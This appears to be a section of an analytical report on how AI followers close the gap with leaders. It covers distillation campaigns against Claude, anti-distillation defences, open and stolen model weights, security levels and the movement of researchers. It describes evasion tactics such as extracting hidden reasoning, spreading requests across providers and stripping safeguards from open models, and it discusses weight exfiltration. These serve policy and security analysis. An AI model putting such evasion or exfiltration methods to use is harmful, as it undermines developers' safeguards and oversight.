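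In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Its counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek, the only two developers with figures in both this report and the February one, were much larger than in February.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
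| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

Anthropic says the seventh, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly got similar transcripts by setting up a shell company that resold access to American models.

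Anthropic traced the February campaigns by matching internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which pointed to senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is fairly detailed, but outsiders can't check the account records, and Anthropic's two reports include no replies from the companies. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for tighter export controls.

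The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the companies copied. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot showed its users the answers as if they came from its Kimi models. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also used it for research and engineering. The count may also miss some copying, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects on its own models.

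Lambert estimated that the February exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. The examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 came to 20 billion. Nearly all of the February total came from MiniMax and Moonshot, and Lambert thought DeepSeek's share would make a negligible difference to its next model. DeepSeek's two weeks in July involved about 80 times as many exchanges. But DeepSeek had released a preview of V4 in April, so the July data can't explain how good that model was.

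### The "critical core" claim

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further than Anthropic in a joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names six developers and concludes from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of their campaigns that distillation is the core of their work, not a supplement. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

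The scale of the requests shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. A company might send millions of requests to Claude because that is slightly cheaper than the alternative. To support the claim, the agencies would need to estimate how good the models would have been without the data, but the advisory mainly describes which models each company copied and which skills it wanted.

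The dates in that case are also confusing. The advisory says that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before at least eight of the 12 existed. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August 2025 and at the end of September, after the period the advisory gives.

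DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may mean those later versions. That would explain most of the list but leave little evidence about the original R1, whose low cost caused the alarm. Of the teachers named, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time to train it. Neither is a reasoning model, and OpenAI's o1, the obvious one to copy, isn't on the list.

A similar doubt applies to Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the American frontier in 2026. The advisory says Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, less than seven weeks before K3 appeared. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert judges that this was too late for Fable to have had much effect. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot relayed customer requests mostly to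 Opus, an older model family, and the only company it describes targeting Fable is Zhipu. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, and Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in the last stage of K3's training.

The advisory is more persuasive about cost. DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out what it would have cost to produce any data the company took from American models.

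### What followers would do without it

CNAS makes a stronger case than the agencies do. It points out that these are competent companies in a ruthless market, which would be unlikely to put so much effort into something that didn't help. China also has few firms like Scale AI, which pay experts to write training data for American developers, so Chinese companies may have few other sources of such data. Once one company's models have acquired an American model's skills, the other companies can train on those models' outputs.

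This evidence shows that distillation is worth the trouble, but Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks the companies don't need it. In his view, copied data mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the real leaps in ability. DeepSeek showed this in the original R1 paper by also training a version with reinforcement learning alone, which learned to reason, although it was less efficient and somewhat odd. Millidge adds that American developers also copy reasoning, but from human experts they pay. China has plenty of experts, but its companies prefer Claude because it is cheaper and less trouble. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so Millidge knows the method well but has some interest in defending it.

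Lambert is closer to the middle. He thinks copied reasoning helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and that the developer must then carry out a long programme of filtering and reinforcement learning. As that programme grows, copied data accounts for less of the final result. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers have had good results with smaller ones, including open models that anyone may use.

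CNAS and Lambert disagree about grading in particular. CNAS argues that if a follower can use Claude to grade its model's attempts at long tasks, distillation helps with reinforcement learning itself as well as the preparation for it. Lambert replies that such grading is messy, that the best models cost too much to use this way, and that the known cases involved few samples.

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that a model's answers don't reveal its design. For example, DeepSeek had to invent its own ways of processing long texts efficiently. It also accuses the United States of double standards, because the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The comparison is weak because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on.

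Interconnected, whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, expects that cutting them off from rivals' outputs would set them back only temporarily. It argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack data, while developers inside large technology groups can use their parent company's. Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba, so developers inside large groups evidently distil too. But the prediction of a temporary setback still holds, because a data industry is much easier to build than a chip industry.

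How much losing access would lengthen a lead depends on whether it would delay followers once or slow them permanently. Suppose a follower improves as fast as the leader did at the same level. If it needs six months to build its own supply of data and makes no progress meanwhile, its lag grows by six months and then stops growing. If it permanently loses a quarter of its speed, its lag grows by three months every year. Millidge and Interconnected expect something like a one-time delay, while the agencies' claim implies a permanent slowdown or worse.

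Directly testing how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS points out that nobody outside the companies has the necessary data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. On the evidence so far, distillation probably shortens the gap by some months, but nobody has proven that Chinese progress depends on it.

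### What the defences have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news account of the announcement, describes three layers of defence. Anthropic restricts who can reach Claude's full reasoning, uses automatic filters to block attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive by tightening limits and charging for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

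Anthropic tested how much the hidden reasoning helps a student model. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed 44% more of the tasks but kept 89% of the other student's score. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) got a similar result in *Compress-Distill*, using shortened reasoning they designed to be useful for training. Their students kept up to 96% of the accuracy that full reasoning gave, though full reasoning was always best.

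Neither of Anthropic's results measures how long followers take to catch up. A 99% cut in data doesn't make a follower 99% slower, because a student model probably learns much more from the first few billion tokens than from the last few hundred billion. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the earlier ones, they contained at least 1.5 trillion tokens, and 1% of that is 15 billion. Not all of those tokens were reasoning, and newer skills may need more data, but a determined follower could still get a useful amount.

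Followers also keep the outputs they collected before the defences improved. Any slowdown would appear only in models trained since then, so we can't yet tell from gaps measured in autumn 2026 whether the defences worked.

OpenAI has reported progress on the same problem. In its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI also found that student models learned coding and defensive security work better from exact reasoning than from summaries. The extraction tests covered only attacks that OpenAI knew how to try, and distillers will look for others.

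When one company improves its defences, distillers can move to another. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Distillers can also spread their requests over several cloud providers, so each company sees only a fragment of the campaign. Some providers promise customers not to share their conversations with the model's developer, which makes a campaign harder to spot.

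The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away meaningful revenue, from requests totalling trillions of tokens, and that its filters wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. O'Shei objects on safety grounds that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong. With only a summary, they may notice too late.

The joint advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic had already tried something similar with Fable 5, but apologised in June after researchers complained that hidden changes could distort their experiments (WinBuzzer, 2026). Anthropic now visibly switches suspected distillers to a weaker model, which is fairer to people it suspects wrongly but also alerts real distillers that they have been detected.

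### Laws and sanctions

On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter foreign companies that extract American models' abilities. To become law, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and, normally, be signed by the president. The next day, in a memorandum called NSTM-4, the White House science office promised to help companies share information and to explore ways of holding foreign distillers accountable. It also described ordinary distillation as a legitimate part of AI development.

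By July, Trump administration officials had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could also address distillation. According to Just Security, the government could already act in stages under existing law.

Distillers break American companies' terms of use, and many allegedly use false identities or stolen payment cards, which is fraud regardless of what they do with the answers. It is much less clear that training on a competitor's answers is theft. According to Fudan's commentary in May, no clear legal precedent settled whether it infringes intellectual property. Even a new law would be hard to enforce because, as Lambert points out, getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

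## Released and stolen model weights

If another company has already published a good model's weights, followers can use those instead of getting past the leader's defences. Such releases mostly help weaker developers catch up with one another. Theft could shrink a lead much more, because the thief gets the leader's best model without training anything.

### What a download gives

A company that sells access to a model can watch how customers use it, refuse to serve them, or withdraw the model. It gives up this control when it releases the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model in private, retrain it and study its internal workings. An open model can also be more useful for training other models than a closed one of the same ability, because developers can see its probabilities for every possible next token as well as its text.

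Users can remove the safeguards too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that removing them from Zhipu's newest open model costs a few thousand dollars of compute. According to the committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that this model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier, which kept that ability from most attackers for only about that long.

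Epoch AI reported in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. If Zhipu decided that releasing such a model was a mistake, it could do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

### More followers at the same distance

Suppose the leader scores 160 on the ECI, its closest follower scores 152, and ten other developers score between 130 and 145. If the closest follower releases its model weights, the other ten have a 152-point model the same day. The leader is still eight points ahead, but it now has eleven rivals at that distance instead of one.

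The number of rivals matters if the leader wants to slow down, because only one has to be careless enough to race ahead. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does rises from 20% with one rival to about 91% with eleven.

Released or stolen weights erode a lead less than they might seem to, because they provide a finished model and not the ability to make the next one. They don't reveal the training data or much about the methods. The venture capital firm Sequoia points out in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that a downloaded model keeps working if its developer stops releasing new ones, but its users fall behind. A developer that downloads a model and can't improve it falls another month behind the leaders with each month that passes.

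The largest open models are also hard to use. In Lambert's *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect says Kimi K3 needs a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips just to load. Lambert thinks it might take outsiders an extra month to retrain K3 and use it on a large scale.

### A year from the frontier to a home computer

Smaller open models can run on a single gaming graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI worked out when frontier models had first performed as well as the best of these models. It used two sets of exam-style questions (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro), the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. According to the text of the study on Longterm Wiki, the smaller models were 6 to 12 months behind frontier models.

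The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size would need 80 gigabytes of memory, more than the card's 32. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the requirement to 20 gigabytes.

Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The four benchmarks are also weak evidence about long agentic tasks, where large models may keep more of an advantage. Epoch had listed no newer version of the study by late November 2026, so the figure is more than a year old. A few months after the study, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was still falling by a factor of five to ten each year, so a job that cost $100 would cost $10 to $20 a year later.

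The lag between frontier models and those that run on consumer hardware matters more for misuse than for competition between developers. Someone with a gaming card can't overtake the leader, because training a frontier model takes far more compute than running a small one. But if that lag still holds, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its newest model has roughly a year before people can run a model with a similar ability at home, where no company can monitor them.

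### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

An open model can also help other developers train their own. The American company Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then began the next stage of training with examples written by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at problems, which took far more compute than training on the examples.

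| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 29.4% | 29.7% | 35.9% | 53.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.3% | 63.8% | 71.3% | 84.6% |
| FORTRESS (safety under harmful requests) | 54.1% | 78.0% | 65.6% | 96.0% |

Inkling roughly matched K2.5 on the first two tests and did much better on the third. It was still behind K2.6, which Moonshot had released almost three months earlier, and a long way behind Fable 5. Moonshot's release of K2.5 therefore helped another follower get started without bringing it close to the frontier. It is hard to tell how much K2.5 contributed, because so much training came afterwards. Inkling's much better safety score suggests that a student model need not inherit its teacher's weak safeguards.

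Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) adds that the company is focusing on models customers can adapt, not on beating OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sequoia finds it paradoxical that American companies may train on the outputs of Chinese open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid them to do the same with GPT or Claude. If Moonshot did distil Claude, as Anthropic alleges, Thinking Machines may have learned from Claude indirectly. Sequoia suggests that the leading American companies sell training rights to approved firms in the United States and allied countries, perhaps only for older models. That would shorten the top company's lead over its domestic rivals. It would also help Chinese developers if the buyers released their models openly, which the proposal allows.

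### Why companies release or withhold

A leader can charge a high price for its best model and would lose much of that income by giving it away. A follower gives up less, because customers have less reason to pay for a second-best model, and releasing that model for free may attract developers who would otherwise ignore it. This helps explain why most strong open models come from followers. Lambert thinks Alibaba's small open models also bring developers to its large cloud business.

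These incentives can change quickly. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would protect privacy, become safer through public scrutiny and let outside developers improve Meta's technology. By April 2026, Epoch AI was citing reports that Meta had discussed abandoning the open release of its largest Llama 4 model and would keep its next generation closed. Just before Epoch published, Meta was reportedly planning to release open versions "eventually". By contrast, Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success with R1.

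Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed models in the spring of 2026, but in July it announced that its next large Qwen model would be open. The same month, China's president, Xi Jinping, committed the country to openness in a speech. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But the committee also reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

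Whether open models keep pace depends on who releases their models as well as on who makes technical progress. Suppose the best open developer is five months behind the leader and the next best is eight. If the first stops releasing its models, the gap between the best open and closed models grows to eight months, although nobody's research has slowed. The leader gains no extra time for safety work, because its closest rival is still five months behind. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expected open models to keep trailing by a fairly steady margin and thought that distillation probably explained much of their ability to keep up. Chinese developers also build on one another's work, which Lambert treated as an unknown that might one day produce a breakthrough.

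### Chinese models in American companies

The two House committees published their report on 20 November 2026. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The companies' own evidence shows how widely they use Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could easily replace most of its Chinese models, but replacing one that is part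 of a larger system might take six months.

Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. So far, this kind of adoption has given followers influence and a large group of outside developers but little money for chips, though the new licences could change that.

The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models to compete with them (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). American open models would reduce dependence on China, but Chinese developers could download them too. If they were better than China's own models, releasing them would shorten the American lead.

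### Stealing a lead

Suppose a follower is six months behind and steals a model that the leader finished a month ago. Its lag drops to one month. If it then improves at 80% of the leader's speed through the same levels, the lag grows by 0.2 months every month and reaches 3.4 months after a year.

A theft doesn't necessarily end a lead permanently, but it can remove safety time when the leader needs it. A developer that pauses because its newest model is dangerous has no safety time left if a less careful rival already has a copy. A long pause also gives thieves more time to steal the model.

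Model weights are a valuable target because they contain the results of all the compute, data and research that went into a model, according to the American research organisation RAND (2024). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's basic design, which is easier to steal, and enough chips to run it. RAND estimated that running a model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Open releases make theft somewhat less useful, because the thief gains only what the stolen model can do beyond the best free one.

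### How well developers protect their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks |
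| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

Each level adds protections to the one below. SL2 keeps weights on servers and off personal devices, SL3 requires several people to approve sensitive access, and SL4 uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. That limit helps because frontier models are large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, and the security team might notice in that time.

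ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's account of that document, lists ten controls that Anthropic uses, including limits on outgoing data. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

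Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at about SL3, though this is an outsider's estimate. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes that Anthropic meets even its own standard.

Companies' plans don't go much further. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry. Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL4 only once AI can do AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* finds OpenAI's commitments vague. Experts are still working out what SL5 would involve, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. If the SL3 estimate is right, a lead over a capable state lasts only until that state makes a serious effort to steal the model.

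### What the public record can show

The known leaks of model weights are old. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both companies were already sharing weights with outsiders, so these cases are weak evidence of how well a closed developer guards its best model.

More recent incidents exposed technical information and access to a model. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors didn't reach the weights.

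Two more cases followed in October. In one, TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports, an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A hidden recorder would be better suited to stealing ideas than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some valuable methods.

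In the other case, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

This record is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and a government could use the copy in secret for research or to help train its own models. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

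Suppose there was a 30% chance that a theft had happened, and that the public would have heard about only one theft in five by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only slightly:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

Nobody appears to have measured how much securing model weights slows followers down. RAND's security levels are based on expert judgement about which attacks are feasible, not on data about how quickly thieves catch up. An undetected theft would also distort measurements of the gap between leaders and followers, because the follower would seem to have made unusually fast progress on its own.

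Weight theft will probably become more tempting. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects this to happen as companies check their customers more strictly and block distillation. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for advanced AI that would class the unauthorised removal of weights as a "critical safety incident", but companies cannot report thefts they have not noticed.

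## Researchers and ideas that move between developers

Stolen weights give a rival one finished model, while knowing how the leader trained it would help the rival build the next one too. Some of that knowledge is in published papers, and more of it spreads when researchers change employers. Rivals can also learn a good deal just from hearing that something works. If only one of ten equally promising research directions works, a developer will have to try 5.5 of them on average to find it, while a rival that hears which one worked has to try only that one.

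### Copying o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning and published little about the training, so rivals knew that the approach worked but not exactly how. Several had their own reasoning models within months.

| Date | Model | Developer | Weeks after o1-preview | Estimated training compute (operations) |
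|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 0 | 4 × 10²⁵ (for o1) |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 10 | – |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 14 | – |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 19 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 | – |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 37 | – |

DeepSeek had the idea working in a preview after ten weeks, but took much longer to match o1-preview. The original R1 was still 12.1 points behind on the combined score that Cloutier and colleagues use, and only the May version closed that gap.

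Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek needed only a tenth of OpenAI's compute, though Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little. Most of the difference would then come from DeepSeek's base model, which took less compute to train, so the estimates are a poor measure of how much compute it took to copy the idea.

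Release dates may also overstate how long the copying took. Epoch has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, although Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February.

Rivals probably had clues about o1 before OpenAI announced it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on letting models think for longer. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI, both signs that it was working on this too. Rivals already working on the problem could copy o1 much faster than if it had been a complete surprise.

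### Copying AlphaFold 2

The academics who tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, started further behind. AlphaFold 2 far outperformed its competitors in a contest in late 2020. About seven months later, a small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold.

The team knew what kind of data DeepMind's network took in, that it used attention (a way of weighing how parts of the input relate to each other), and that it predicted the final structure directly. But the team didn't know the detailed architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

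RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely the predicted shapes match the real ones, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, so the copy was about twice as far from a perfect score. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute. A rough description was therefore enough for a small team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months, but some of the remaining gap was probably due to details that DeepMind hadn't yet published.

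### What does not travel with the idea

A rival that learns an idea immediately still has to make it work in its own systems. Epoch points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy the leaders. Once the idea works, the rival must train a new model, which might take three months.

The delays add up. If a leader gets a method working in January and announces it in March, a follower that spends two months on experiments and three on training will finish in August, seven months behind. If the follower hires someone in January who knows the method, it could finish in June. If the new employee also knows enough to skip the experiments, the follower could finish in April, still three months behind because hiring doesn't shorten the training run.

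A researcher's experience is more valuable than any single secret. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that the strategic worry is tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful. Researchers can't easily write this knowledge down, and they take it with them when they leave.

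### Whether Chinese researchers go home

Most leading Chinese AI researchers who were working in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 of them who had papers at NeurIPS, a top AI conference, in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones, and 3 had gone elsewhere.

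The ten who left had an unusually large effect. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology groups and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. But Yang left a university, where most of what someone learns is already public. Leading developers have more to fear when their own researchers leave. Yao Shunyu, for example, was a top OpenAI researcher before he became chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

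In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution looked at the 356 people who co-wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% had ended up in China. This doesn't contradict the findings above, because a Chinese company's researchers mostly live in China, and the sample misses nearly everyone who stayed in America. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Chinese researchers return.

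DeepSeek appears to rely little on returnees. Johnston and Zegart could trace the careers of 271 DeepSeek authors, and 145 of them, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Only 80 had any American affiliation. In the first edition of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, 63% of those with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. But the 80 were the most cited group, so they may matter more than their number suggests.

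A growing number of Chinese researchers never leave China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Top researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-educated researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |

People still move mostly towards the United States, which had 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees for every American-educated researcher in China. Stan (2026) notes in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data comes from career histories that researchers report themselves. The count also misses people who don't publish. Peking University replaced Google as the top employer, but a company that keeps more of its research secret would fall in this ranking even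 if it lost no one.

The change is smaller among Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates. According to SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, more than 90% of those who earned science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates. If these trends continue, fewer people will carry American methods to China, and Chinese developers will also need them less.

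### What Meta's hiring produced

The biggest recent test of whether a company can reach the frontier by hiring took place in the United States, at Meta. Its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars (*Life After Llama*). Several of the new staff came from OpenAI.

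The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine weeks behind the best American models on Epoch's index. Fortune (2026) reported that an updated version in July was still behind the leaders on one coding benchmark. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says came 14 months after it began rebuilding its AI work from the ground up (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

In Meta's own tests, its new models beat GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding and memory. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testing company Vals also ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks.

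This is good evidence that a company can catch up in little more than a year, but not that hiring alone was responsible. Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, twice as much as the year before and ten times what it paid for its share of Scale AI. It trained Muse Wonder in a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. Most followers couldn't match these resources even if they hired the same researchers.

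Start-ups founded by people who left leading developers provide similar evidence. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and by April 2026 it probably had the best model in the world. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025, but its first model, Inkling, was well behind the frontier. Anthropic had more time and raised far more money for chips.

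Meta's success also makes it harder for any other American company to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have called for an industry-wide slowdown, but Mark Zuckerberg has rejected the idea, Forlini reports. A leader that stopped to do safety work would now have Meta, another well-funded rival, close behind it.

### Who gains from the exchange

Leading developers also learn from followers, whose papers they can read. DeepSeek has published several of its best ideas, including ways to use less memory and to do reinforcement learning with less compute. The median DeepSeek author's citation count rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers quickly took up the company's 2025 work.

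Leading developers can also hire researchers from developers that are behind them. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which makes the American salaries about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Stan reports that Chinese companies have started giving engineers shares to keep them. Many university researchers also move to the richest companies. Developers clustered around San Francisco probably learn more from one another than distant rivals do.

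Epoch therefore doubts that the movement of ideas favours followers very much. A simple model shows when that is right. Let the leader have L new ideas a year and the follower F. If the leader can use a share *a* of the follower's ideas, and the follower a share *b* of the leader's, then

leader's total = L + aF

follower's total = F + bL

Here are the results for a leader with 100 ideas a year and a follower with 40, assuming no two ideas are the same.

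| | Leader's total | Follower's total | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 100 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| Each uses half of the other's ideas | 120 | 90 | 1.3 times |
| Leader uses all, follower uses half | 140 | 90 | 1.6 times |
| Leader uses all, follower uses a tenth | 140 | 50 | 2.8 times |

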